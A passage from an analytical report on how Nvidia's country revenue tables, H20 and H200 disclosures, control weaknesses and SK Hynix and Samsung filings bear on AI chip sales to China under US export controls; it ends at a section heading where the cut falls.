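| Billed to China, American customer | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Billed to Taiwan or elsewhere, Chinese customer | 0 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Billed to Taiwan or elsewhere, American customer | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

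Chinese companies account for a third of the Singapore invoices in case A, none in case B and half in case C. They could mathematically account for all of them, but American companies would then have to account for nearly everything Nvidia billed to China. Finding the actual share would require a table that breaks down sales by both billing location and customer headquarters, which Nvidia has never published.

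In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia's China sales were $9.7 billion by customer headquarters and $5.5 billion by billing location, a gap of $4.2 billion. In the next quarter they were $4.0 billion and $2.8 billion, a gap of $1.2 billion. Nvidia stopped selling the H20 to customers in China between those two quarters. The simplest explanation for the shrinking gap is that Nvidia had been billing Chinese companies outside China for H20s, perhaps $3 billion worth in the April quarter. This makes kakashiii111's guess of at least $1 billion through Singapore look more reasonable than it did on the Singapore line alone. However, the invoices could have gone to another country, and the sales needed no licence at the time.

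### The $7.9 billion from Chinese companies in the quarter to July 2026

Nvidia's sales to companies with headquarters in China fell to $3.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025. They were $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026 and $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, almost double the figure a year earlier.

Licensed accelerators account for little of this. Nvidia put its H200 shipments at less than 1% of data centre revenue, or about $0.9 billion, so at least $7.0 billion came from other products.

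Graphics cards are an obvious candidate. Some companies that build Nvidia's gaming chips into cards, such as Colorful in Shenzhen, have their headquarters in China and sell worldwide. Lenovo, which has its registered office in Hong Kong, sells PCs and workstations in most countries. If Nvidia sells a chip directly to one of these companies, the revenue belongs in the China line even if the final buyer is in Germany.

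But Nvidia's entire revenue from outside the data centre, which it calls Edge Computing, was only $7.2 billion worldwide. If such products accounted for the whole $7.0 billion, Chinese companies would have bought 97% of them. All American PC brands and Taiwanese card makers combined would have bought only about $0.2 billion, which isn't credible.

The quarter to October 2025 gives a more realistic share. H20 sales were insignificant that quarter, and Nvidia's revenue from outside the data centre was $5.8 billion. Even if Chinese companies had spent their entire $3.0 billion on products outside the data centre, they would have accounted for 51% of that revenue. The table below applies this share and some others to the July 2026 quarter.

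| Chinese companies' share of Edge Computing revenue | Edge Computing products they bought ($ billion) | Data centre products other than the H200 that they must also have bought ($ billion, at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 7.0 | 0 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 51% | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 5.2 |

Unless the Chinese share had risen a lot since October 2025, Chinese companies bought more than $3 billion of data centre products that were not licensed H200s. The growth between April and July 2026 supports the same conclusion. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies rose by $3.3 billion in that quarter, while Edge Computing revenue rose by only $0.8 billion worldwide. Even if Chinese companies accounted for the entire Edge Computing increase, and H200 sales went from nothing to the 1% limit, $1.6 billion of the growth would remain. That remainder must have come from other data centre products, unless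 Chinese card and PC makers replaced other buyers on a large scale within three months.

Networking equipment could be part of the answer, because Chinese data centres need switches and cables whether or not they can get Nvidia's latest accelerators. Nvidia's October 2025 report listed networking revenue separately, and it was 16% of data centre revenue, but Nvidia has since replaced that split with one by type of customer. If networking was still 16% in July 2026, it brought in about $14 billion, and Chinese companies would have had to buy 23% of it to account for $3.3 billion. That is possible but looks high, because Nvidia attributed much of its networking growth to equipment inside its newest systems, which it could not sell to Chinese companies without a licence.

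Chinese server makers might also have bought parts for machines they sell in other countries, which would raise the China figure without any chip going to a Chinese user. But the headquarters test in US export law applies to these companies too, so without a licence they could lawfully buy only less powerful chips or other components.

That leaves purchases for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad. These would fit the figures well, since reported China revenue is large but shipments to China are very small. They would also fit the timing of the May 2026 guidance on sales to Chinese-owned buyers, which BIS issued about five weeks into Nvidia's July quarter.

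Nvidia's statement about shipments doesn't rule this out, because it covers only deliveries of Hopper products to China. The revenue figures don't confirm it either, because only purchases made directly from Nvidia or through a Chinese supplier would appear in the China line, and Chinese companies often get their servers from other suppliers.

The most likely explanation is a mix of products, with graphics cards and PCs the largest part and networking equipment a substantial one. The filings are consistent with anything from no accelerators for Chinese data centres abroad to several billion dollars' worth. Breaking down the China figure by product would narrow this range considerably, and Nvidia presumably has the records to do so.

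The next quarter will be harder to compare because licensed sales grew. *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data centre products to China in the quarter to October 2026. That is at least 2.7 times the upper limit for the July quarter, so a further rise in Nvidia's China figure would not by itself suggest purchases abroad.

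### Chinese owners with American head offices

Sorting revenue by customers' headquarters can also hide Chinese purchases. In November 2026, CBS News published an investigation into Nvidia chips that had reached American-based companies with Chinese owners. Some of these companies then leased or sold the chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's summary, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

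Suppose one of these companies has its head office in California, belongs to a parent company in Shanghai and buys accelerators directly from Nvidia. Nvidia does not say in its segment note whether "headquarters" refers to the direct buyer or to its ultimate parent. If it refers to the direct buyer, the sale counts as American revenue, even if the buyer sends the chips to Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer.

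Nvidia's accounts could list a customer as American while BIS treats it as Chinese, because US export law takes the customer's ultimate parent into account. A sale within the United States is not an export, so the licence requirement would arise when the chips leave the country, after Nvidia has recorded the revenue.

The CBS findings are also relevant to Nvidia's 99% statement about its Singapore invoices. If the "U.S.-based" customers in that statement include American companies with Chinese owners, the statement is weaker evidence about Chinese access to chips than it appears, though Chinese ownership does not prove that a Chinese company used the chips.

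The Taiwan line obscures the destination of far larger sums. In the October 2025 report, in its first estimate published with the new table, Nvidia put the share of the quarter's data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers that was for end customers in the United States and Europe at 86%. Its later estimate for all of fiscal 2026 was only 76%. If both estimates are right and data centre products made up a steady share of Taiwanese purchases, the average for the other three quarters was about 71%.

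Taiwanese customers spent $27.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026, three times as much as a year earlier, and Nvidia gave no such estimate in its segment note. The same report shows how much the table depends on purchasing arrangements. Between the April and July quarters, revenue from Taiwanese companies more than doubled, from $12.0 billion, while revenue from American companies fell by 6%. Over the same period, Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud and internet companies, most of which are American, rose by 13%. American cloud companies were probably getting a larger share of their chips through Taiwanese server makers, rather than buying less.

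### The dispute over Nvidia's motive

The switch to customer headquarters attracted little attention until November 2026, when Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed became a scandal. Rogelberg pointed out, as the Wall Street Journal had, that Nvidia dropped the Singapore line from its reports soon after June 2025, when it put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to. Nvidia did not answer Rogelberg's question about whether the two events were connected.

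Shiva Rajgopal, a professor of accounting and auditing at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that correlation is not causation and that public information is not enough to determine why Nvidia made the change. An audit expert quoted in Rogelberg's article called the timing "curious".

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that Nvidia changed the table to hide its Singapore figure. After it blocked Megaspeed, Nvidia published another report, for the quarter to 27 July 2025, that still listed Singapore separately, at a record $10.2 billion. If Nvidia had been in a hurry to hide the figure, it could have changed the table then. The Singapore figure also probably would not have exposed Megaspeed, which got many of its chips through suppliers rather than from Nvidia.

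The new basis also raised Nvidia's reported China revenue, by $7.9 billion for fiscal 2025 alone, so playing down its Chinese business was probably not the company's main aim. Nvidia may still have wanted to get rid of the Singapore figure, which kept causing it political trouble, even if it sincerely believed that customer headquarters was the better basis. The accounting standard would have allowed Nvidia to keep that figure as an extra line or footnote. Because Nvidia dropped it, readers can't follow the series beyond July 2025.

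According to EconoTimes, Jensen Huang told the Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the new presentation was meant to show investors where Nvidia's chips ultimately went. He said the full picture also includes the buyer and where the finished computers run.

Huang testified as Nvidia's chief executive. According to reports from mid-November, he had stepped down and Colette Kress, the finance chief, was leading the company in the interim. Nvidia has since announced his return as president, chief executive and director. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) dates his return to 23 November. This matters because a chief executive has to certify the company's annual and quarterly reports.

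John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, objected that the location of a customer's headquarters cannot by itself show where a chip ended up. He therefore considered Huang's explanation inconsistent with filings that Huang had signed or certified. Stark accepted that companies may sort revenue by headquarters and did not claim that the new method broke any rule. He also said that Nvidia's filings since 2024 had consistently treated Singapore as a billing location.

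Stark is right about the table. Nvidia warned in the note that shipping locations and end customers may be elsewhere, and its estimate for Taiwan implied that most of the data centre products in that line were for customers in other countries. In 2025, Nvidia wrote that it made the switch to give a better picture of its revenue. That reason is more modest than the one Huang gave the senators and easier to defend, at least in the case of American cloud companies that had been receiving their invoices in Singapore.

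Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren have asked Nvidia to explain in writing by 14 December why it changed the method. Internal documents from the months before November 2025 would be better evidence of its motive than anything in the published accounts. Senator Angela Alsobrooks asked Huang whether the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting. He said he knew of discussions with the agency but not the details.

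### The late report and the weaknesses in Nvidia's controls

Nvidia's report for the quarter to 25 October 2026 was due on 4 December, the day after the hearing, and Nvidia missed the deadline. Three days before it, Kress had told an investor conference that the company still expected to file on time. Nvidia usually files its quarterly report on the day it announces its results (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*), and it had announced this quarter's results on 17 November. In a notice to the SEC, which Kress signed, Nvidia said it planned to file within the five-day extension that the rules allow, which runs to 9 December.

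In the notice, Nvidia disclosed material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to catch errors and misconduct before they affect its accounts. A weakness is material if a significant error could get through without anyone noticing in time. *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (Bomey, 2026) quotes the notice on two failures. Senior managers had not reported relationships that company policy required them to. Staff had also failed to pass earlier internal reports about a former executive to the right people, and the policy did not specify when they had to.

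Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation on 8 November into whether Huang's connection with a former Megaspeed executive broke US law or company policy. The investigation now also covers possible breaches of export controls and a possible conflict of interest between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of field operations, and a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer.

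Second Order by TKN reports that on 3 December Nvidia decided investors should no longer rely on its conclusions about these controls in the annual report for fiscal 2026 and the two quarterly reports after it. The same applies to the opinion on the controls by its auditor, PwC. As recently as August, in the report for the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia's management had concluded that its disclosure controls were effective.

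Nvidia also said that the weaknesses had not caused any misstatement in its past accounts, according to both Second Order by TKN and Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026). Accounts can be correct even if the controls over them are weak, and PwC's opinion on the controls is separate from its opinion on the accounts.

The two failures have no obvious connection to how Nvidia sorts customers by country. An executive's undisclosed relationship with someone at a customer could affect whether Nvidia sold to that customer and how carefully it checked where the chips were going, but it would not change where the customer has its head office. The figures for fiscal 2024 and 2025 therefore remain the best available, though readers have to take more of Nvidia's assurances about them on trust than before December.

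The notice also contains a disclosure more relevant to where chips go. Nvidia is re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" to see whether they complied with US rules and whether they affect its accounts and controls, as ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) also reports. Nvidia's statement that its past accounts contain no misstatement concerns the weaknesses it has already found, so it doesn't rule out the unfinished review finding one.

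Nvidia has not published the size of these shipments, the dates or the buyers. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $30.3 billion of its revenue in the October 2026 quarter, according to a Taipei Times report that Second Order by TKN cites. That is not the amount under review, because the notice refers to shipments in Taiwan, while the $30.3 billion covers Taiwanese companies wherever they received the goods. Second Order by TKN assumes that the shipments all went to Taiwanese server makers, which is plausible, but a foreign company could also have taken delivery in Taiwan.

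If the review finds violations, Nvidia could face fines and might have to move or reverse some revenue. Its reported China revenue would probably stay the same even if some of the chips had ended up in China, because Nvidia sorts revenue by direct customer.

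## Sales of chips made for China before and after each control

Nvidia's country table combines all its products, so statements about a single chip are more useful. Sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, roughly match sales of AI accelerators to Chinese buyers.

Such statements can measure different things, depending on their wording. "H20 sales" includes sales to buyers outside China, such as the roughly $650 million of H20s that Nvidia sold to one customer in the quarter to July 2025. "Sales to China-based customers" refers to where the buyer is based. Of these three phrases, only "shipments to China" refers directly to chips entering the country.

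### Reading sales, charges, unshipped orders and forecasts together

When a control stops sales of a chip, its maker may publish up to four figures about the chip. Product sales are revenue from chips already delivered. An inventory charge is a loss on stock that the company no longer expects to sell at full value, and on related commitments to suppliers. Unshipped orders are sales that the control blocked before the quarter ended. Sales guidance is the company's forecast for the next quarter, which may estimate lost revenue or assume no revenue from China.

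Adding these figures together can count the same chip more than once. Suppose a company has 1,000 finished chips that cost $5,000 each to make and sell for $12,000, and a new control blocks an order for all of them. The company reports $12 million of unshipped orders and a $5 million charge. If the customer would have taken the chips a few weeks later, the next forecast may also include the same $12 million as lost revenue. The three figures add up to $29 million, although the chips would have sold for $12 million.

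A charge also doesn't show how many chips exist. It is based on cost rather than price, and it can include components not yet made into chips.

### October 2022: a weak market and a replacement chip

Nvidia did not publish quarterly sales of the A800 and H800, the chips it designed for China after the first controls. The best continuous series for those years is revenue billed to China, including Hong Kong, from its quarterly and annual reports. The January quarters are calculated the same way as for Singapore.

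| Quarter to | Billed to China ($ billion) | Share of Nvidia's revenue | New control in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 2.1 | 25% | |
| July 2022 | 1.6 | 24% | |
| October 2022 | 1.1 | 19% | A100 and H100 |
| January 2023 | 1.0 | 16% | |
| April 2023 | 1.6 | 22% | |
| July 2023 | 2.7 | 20% | |
| October 2023 | 4.0 | 22% | A800 and H800, in the last week |
| January 2024 | 1.9 | 9% | |
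| April 2024 | 2.5 | 10% | |
| July 2024 | 3.7 | 12% | |
| October 2024 | 5.4 | 15% | |
| January 2025 | 5.5 | 14% | |
| April 2025 | 5.5 | 13% | H20 |
| July 2025 | 2.8 | 6% | |

The US government imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's A100 and H100 accelerators in August 2022, before the general rule that October, according to Nvidia's July 2026 report. Both controls came in the quarter to October 2022, when Nvidia's revenue billed to China fell by 28%.

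The controls probably did not cause most of that drop. China revenue had already fallen by 23% in the previous quarter, before any licence requirement. Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue more than halved between the April and October quarters, and China was a large market for its graphics cards.

Nvidia estimated in August 2022 that the new requirement could affect about $400 million of that quarter's sales to China. It later said that sales of alternative products there had largely offset the loss. The main alternative was the A800, an A100 with connections between chips slow enough to fall below the control's threshold.

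Buyers had little chance to stock up before the 2022 control because the August requirement took effect immediately. The growth in 2023 came after the control, as would be expected if Chinese companies were switching to the A800 and then the H800. But companies worldwide were also rushing to buy AI chips after the release of ChatGPT, so switching doesn't account for all of the growth.

### October 2023: early orders and a sharp fall

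By 2023 Chinese companies had good reason to expect tighter rules. In August of that year, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, with $1 billion for delivery in 2023 and $4 billion for 2024.

China's share of Nvidia's revenue stayed between 20% and 22% before the control. Revenue billed to China grew about two and a half times between the April and October quarters, but so did Nvidia's total revenue. Large early buying should have raised China's share, since most buyers elsewhere had less reason to hurry.

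Chinese companies may still have been trying to buy early. Nvidia could not make enough accelerators for all its customers in 2023, so China's share depended partly on how Nvidia divided its supply. Early orders can also add little to revenue. Most of the chips in the orders that the Financial Times reported were for 2024, and by then Nvidia needed a licence to deliver them.

The new rule was due to take effect 30 days after publication, which would have left time for a last rush of sales. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to its main data centre chips, including the A800 and H800. Nvidia's quarter ended six days later, so almost all of its October quarter came before the control and all of its January quarter came after it.

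Revenue billed to China fell by 52% between those two quarters, while Nvidia's total revenue rose by 22%. The company was growing fast everywhere else, unlike in 2022, so the control is by far the most likely cause.

Nvidia's comments on its data centre business support this. It said that sales of products newly subject to licensing to China and other affected countries had made up about 20% to 25% of data centre revenue over the previous few quarters. For the October quarter, that would be between $2.9 billion and $3.6 billion. In the January quarter, China accounted for a mid-single-digit percentage of data centre revenue, or roughly $0.9 billion. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier figure includes countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

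Nvidia's next replacement, the H20, has a total processing performance of about 2,400, compared with about 15,800 for the H100. But it moves data to and from its memory faster than the H100, which makes it useful for running trained AI models.

By the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia's revenue billed to China had passed its level of a year earlier. The H20 therefore helped restore revenue from China, but Nvidia's other markets had grown much faster, so China's share of its revenue was 15%, down from 22% before the control.

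### April 2025: the H20 figures

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia could not avoid it by reducing processing power again.

Nvidia (2025) published all four kinds of figure in its results announcement for the quarter to 27 April.

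| Disclosure | Amount ($ billion) | Measured at |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales before the licence requirement | 4.6 | Selling price |
| H20 sales it could not ship during the rest of the quarter | 2.5 | Selling price |
| Charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments | 4.5 | Cost |
| H20 revenue missing from the forecast for the July quarter | About 8.0 | Selling price |

Without the control, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the April quarter. It sold $4.6 billion in the first 72 days, about $64 million a day, and had $2.5 billion left to ship in the last 19 days, about $130 million a day, which is roughly double the pace. Chinese companies may have been hurrying to get chips before a control, but suppliers also often ship more towards the end of a quarter.

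Other evidence also suggests that Chinese companies bought early. The Information reported in early April that they had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia's completed, blocked and forecast sales add up to $15.1 billion, or $12.6 billion if the $8.0 billion forecast already includes the orders it could not ship in April. These totals are reasonably consistent with the reported orders. DeepSeek's success had also increased demand for chips that run AI models, so fear of a control was not the only motive.

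Nvidia had warned in mid-April that the charge could be as high as $5.5 billion, but it ended up $1 billion lower because the company could reuse some materials. This is one reason a charge is a poor measure of how many chips a control stopped. Reusing a component in another product reduces the charge without sending any more chips to China.

The $8.0 billion is the least certain figure, because nobody can check how much Nvidia would have sold without the control. Nvidia opposed the restrictions and had a reason to emphasise their cost. But inventing a large figure in a forecast to investors would have been risky. The $8.0 billion is also only 13% more than the $7.1 billion Nvidia had been on course to sell in the previous quarter.

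### The gap between the two China figures

Nvidia's revenue from companies with headquarters in China fell from $9.66 billion in the April 2025 quarter to $3.99 billion in the July quarter. That drop of $5.67 billion is larger than the $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the April quarter, so other products must account for at least $1.1 billion of it, and more if Nvidia sold some of the H20s to American or Taiwanese server makers.

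Networking equipment could explain the difference, because a company that can't get accelerators has less need for switches to connect them. Chinese companies may also have bought other products early in case the government restricted those next. A worldwide slump in graphics cards does not explain the difference, since Nvidia's gaming revenue rose from $3.8 billion to about $4.3 billion between the two quarters.

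Nvidia billed only $5.5 billion to China in the April quarter. Besides H20s billed elsewhere, the gap of just over $4 billion could include equipment for Chinese companies' data centres abroad and graphics chips for Chinese card makers invoiced in other countries.

Nvidia itself classified the customers behind the $4 billion as Chinese, and it did not need a licence to sell them H20s until 9 April, so the $4 billion should not be counted as smuggled chips. A smuggler would try to look like a customer from another country, and Nvidia would then record the sale outside its China revenue.

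### H20 licences without H20 sales

Nvidia sold no H20s to China-based customers in the July 2025 quarter. The $650 million sale outside China let it reverse $180 million of the earlier charge. Companies make such reversals, called releases, when they sell stock they had already written off. The release was 28% of the selling price, close to the share of the price that Nvidia normally spends making its products.

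The US government began granting H20 licences in August 2025. Nvidia then said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the October quarter if political conditions allowed, but it left these sales out of its main forecast. H20 sales that quarter were about $50 million, less than 0.1% of total revenue, which was $57.0 billion according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025).

US controls explain the fall in H20 sales between April and July, but not why sales stayed so low after the US granted licences. Nvidia attributes the continued low sales to restrictions by the Chinese government. After members of the US Congress proposed mandatory security features for AI chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Kress also cited stronger competition in China.

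The licences are therefore a bad guide to how many chips China received. They show what the US government would allow, but in this case the Chinese government restricted purchases more tightly.

### The H200 and the $2.4 billion surprise

The H200 is much more powerful than the chips Nvidia designed for China, and Nvidia sells it worldwide. Total H200 sales would therefore be a poor measure of sales to China, so readers need a separate figure for shipments there.

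In February 2026 the US government began licensing sales of small quantities of H200s to particular Chinese customers, but the Chinese government again restricted purchases. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia recorded a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments, and afterwards it shipped a fraction of what the licences allowed. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75%, products that cost $0.4 billion would sell for about $1.6 billion.

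That charge would have been almost impossible to spot if Nvidia had not mentioned it, because its charges for all surplus stock and commitments came to $2.1 billion in those six months. The H20 charge was much more visible. Without it, Nvidia's adjusted gross margin in the April 2025 quarter would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0%.

Nvidia has to import licensed H200s into the United States for testing, and it pays a 25% tariff on them. It has not been able to pass any of this cost on to customers. If the tariff applied to the full selling price of a $30,000 chip, it would be $7,500, about what the chip would cost to make at Nvidia's usual margin. The tariff adds to Nvidia's costs but doesn't reduce its reported revenue.

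In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the October quarter, plus or minus 2%, assuming no data centre computing revenue from China. It then shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data centre products to China, according to Second Order by TKN. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 accelerators. The Hopper family includes the H200 and the H20, so some of the shipments could have been H20s.

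The forecast's assumption of zero for China turned out to be wrong, but it was not really a prediction. Nvidia could not control whether either government would allow the sales, and leaving them out meant it would not disappoint investors if they fell through. It made the same assumption for the quarter to January 2027, as secwatch.observer notes, even though it had just shipped $2.4 billion of these products.

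Readers could not have worked out Nvidia's shipments to China from its total revenue. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for the October quarter, $7.8 billion more than the middle of its forecast range. Shipments to China were worth less than a third of that difference, and without them revenue would still have been above the top of the range.

Nvidia's next quarterly report may show where these chips came from. A large release of the H200 charge would suggest that Nvidia sold the stock it had written off earlier in the year. If there is no release, Nvidia more likely supplied China from other stock or new production.

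### AMD's MI308

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in accelerators, had its own chip for China, the MI308. The US government also imposed a licence requirement on that chip in April 2025. AMD said in May that it expected to lose about $1.5 billion of revenue that year as a result.

AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million in the quarter to June 2025, while Nvidia recorded its H20 charge in the quarter to April. The timing differs only because AMD's first quarter ended in late March, before the requirement, and Nvidia's ran until 27 April. Comparing the companies' first quarters would wrongly suggest that the control had hit only Nvidia.

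AMD reported no MI308 revenue from China for the quarter to September 2025, and its forecast for the next quarter included none. But it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the December quarter. A year later, Nvidia also had substantial sales in China after a forecast that included none. AMD's forecast for the March 2026 quarter included about $100 million of MI308 sales.

In the December quarter, AMD also released about $360 million of its earlier charge, equal to 92% of its MI308 sales to China, compared with 28% for Nvidia's H20 sale. AMD's chips don't cost 92% of their price to make, so the release probably also covered stock or commitments for chips it had not yet sold.

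AMD's sales also suggest that Beijing's restrictions did not stop all purchases of licensed American accelerators in late 2025. But AMD's December quarter overlaps with Nvidia's October quarter by only about a month, so Chinese policy could have changed in between.

### Why a fall in sales is not a fall in arrivals

Revenue can fall for reasons unrelated to controls, and chips can reach China much earlier or later than the sale. Nvidia records revenue when it sells a chip to a server maker, which may need weeks or months to build and deliver the server. Some of the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold before 9 April 2025 could still have been in factories outside China when the licence requirement began. The server makers would then have needed licences to ship them to China. That sales figure may therefore overstate how many H20s reached China.

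Supply limits make the effect of a control harder to see in Nvidia's total revenue. When customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, Nvidia can use its manufacturing capacity for them instead of China, so its revenue may hardly fall even if China gets far fewer chips. The H20 charge was so large partly because Nvidia could not easily sell a chip designed for China to anyone else.

Product cycles can make a control look more powerful than it was. By July 2026, most of the systems Nvidia shipped used its newer Blackwell chips, and the next generation, Vera Rubin, was about to follow. Demand for older Hopper chips such as the H200 would probably have weakened even without restrictions, so a fall in H200 sales could partly reflect Chinese buyers waiting for better chips.

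Declared sales do not include chips that reach China through other sellers. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced accelerators into China in the three months after the H20 requirement. Nvidia sold no H20s to China-based customers for most of that period. Many of the smuggled chips were B200s, which are far more powerful than the H20.

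## What SK Hynix and Samsung filings add

SK Hynix's and Samsung's filings might provide information about the accelerators that Chinese companies design themselves, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, because those also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's and AMD's sales don't cover these chips. SK Hynix has roughly 60% of the HBM market by revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM chips, the working memory in phones and computers. Each accelerator design uses a fixed number of stacks, and nobody can add more after packaging. A company with 800,000 stacks and a design that needs eight can build at most 100,000 accelerators, however many processors it has.

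Anyone who knew how many stacks Chinese chip designers had received could therefore work out a limit on their production. SK Hynix and Samsung don't publish that number, but they do publish revenue by region, which is much harder to connect to AI chips.

### Revenue by selling subsidiary

SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share listing, sorts revenue by "the location of selling entities," which IFRS 8 permits. In the hypothetical order of 1,000 accelerators, the selling entity was the Irish subsidiary, which never appears in Nvidia's country table. SK Hynix's method would record the whole sale under Ireland.

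| Period | Total revenue (trillion won) | American subsidiaries | Chinese subsidiaries | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32.8 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 30.9% |
| 2024 | 66.2 | 42.0 | 15.5 | 23.5% |
| 2025 | 97.1 | 66.9 | 19.1 | 19.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.6 | 12.8 | 2.7 | 15.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 52.6 | 34.0 | 12.8 | 24.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 79.4 | 50.6 | 19.7 | 24.8% |

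The last row uses dollar figures and percentages from SEC-API.io's *SK hynix* (2026), which summarizes the company's half-year filing. The dollar amounts are converted back into won at the same exchange rate.

SK Hynix's Chinese revenue almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, but its American revenue more than quadrupled, so China's share of its revenue fell. The share recovered in 2026. SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries sold more in the second quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, when their sales were about $13.5 billion.

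Samsung's sales to China rose 53.9% in 2024 to 64.9 trillion won, slightly more than its sales to the United States, according to TechNode (2025). TechNode calls these sales exports, so the figure may cover only sales by the Korean parent company and may not be comparable with SK Hynix's.

Both companies have grown much larger since then. SK Hynix's revenue was 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung's was 195.3 trillion won (Xinhua, 2026, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*), including 147.1 trillion from chips. In all of 2024, Samsung sold only 111.1 trillion won of chips (The Investor, *World’s top memory chipmaker falls behind runner-up SK hynix in chip earnings*).

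SK Hynix's revenue table includes HBM in DRAM, which brought in 74.9 trillion won in 2025, and doesn't list it separately. Sales to the largest customer are a better clue to HBM revenue. One unnamed company bought 23.3 trillion won of products from SK Hynix in 2025, or 23.9% of the total, up from 10.9 trillion in 2024. No customer had reached 10% in 2023. The customer is probably Nvidia, whose purchases also doubled in 2025 according to the headline of The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Earned 66 Trillion Won in U.S. Last Year*. But Nvidia also buys ordinary memory, for graphics cards among other things, so the figure isn't purely HBM.

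Samsung usually names its five largest customers in its Korean business report but gives only their combined share of sales. These customers have included memory distributors.

Inventory figures are even less useful, because a stockpile of HBM in Shenzhen would be in the buyer's inventory and the memory maker would already have recorded a sale. SK Hynix's costs for 2023 included 1.8 trillion won from a reduction in its stock of finished and part-finished goods. The equivalent figure for 2024 was close to zero, so the company's growth that year did not come from selling off old stock. SK Hynix doesn't break these figures down by product.

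### American revenue from memory delivered to Taiwan

SK Hynix makes HBM in South Korea, and TSMC packages most of Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan. If SK Hynix's California subsidiary invoices Nvidia for a batch of HBM stacks and SK Hynix ships them straight to TSMC, the sale counts as US revenue even though the memory has never been in the United States.

The sale would still count as American even if the finished accelerators later went to a server factory in Mexico and a data centre in Malaysia. If SK Hynix instead moved the contract to its Taiwanese subsidiary, its American revenue would fall and its revenue from the rest of Asia would rise, even though the stacks still went to the same plant.

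SK Hynix's 66.9 trillion won of American revenue in 2025 covers everything its US subsidiaries sold, to buyers in any country. The Asia Business Daily mistakenly described it as sales to US customers, though many of the buyers probably are American. The main subsidiary, SK hynix America, had sales of 58.7 trillion won. Much of the rest probably came from Solidigm, the storage business that SK Hynix formed after agreeing to buy Intel's flash memory operations.

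### What is in the China figures

SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries sell memory for phones, PCs and servers. Some of the phones and PCs carry foreign brands and leave China after assembly. A server maker's order would look the same in the accounts whether the memory was for machines that run AI models or machines that handle payroll.

SK Hynix also has factories in Wuxi and Dalian, but memory made there counts as Chinese revenue only if a Chinese subsidiary sells it. TechNode reports that one subsidiary in Wuxi had 2024 sales of 5.6 trillion won, or 36% of SK Hynix's Chinese revenue that year, so that subsidiary's accounts alone would leave out most of the Chinese revenue.

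Samsung's China figure is broader because it includes smartphones, televisions and displays. TechNode, citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that chips made up most of it. Those chips include memory, image sensors and the small processors that control displays.

Higher prices explain the jump in SK Hynix's Chinese revenue in 2026 much better than a sudden increase in AI hardware reaching China would. The company's worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times what it was a year earlier, and its operating profit was 80% of revenue. No memory maker can quadruple its output in a year. Park (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*, attributes the results to rising memory prices and a shift towards more expensive products.

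Prices could also explain why China's share went up. If ordinary memory prices rose faster than HBM prices, customers who mostly buy ordinary memory would account for more of the revenue without receiving any more chips. The largest customer's share of revenue fell from 23.9% in 2025 to 14.8% in the first quarter of 2026, which fits this explanation. If this was the same customer in both periods, its spending still rose, from an average of 5.8 trillion won a quarter to 7.8 trillion, but the rest of SK Hynix's sales grew faster.

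Flash memory, which phones and servers use for storage, may have contributed less in China than elsewhere. China's competition regulator approved the Intel deal on the condition that SK Hynix keep its pricing reasonable, and SK Hynix expected that condition to limit its flash price increases in China in 2026.

### The HBM control of December 2024

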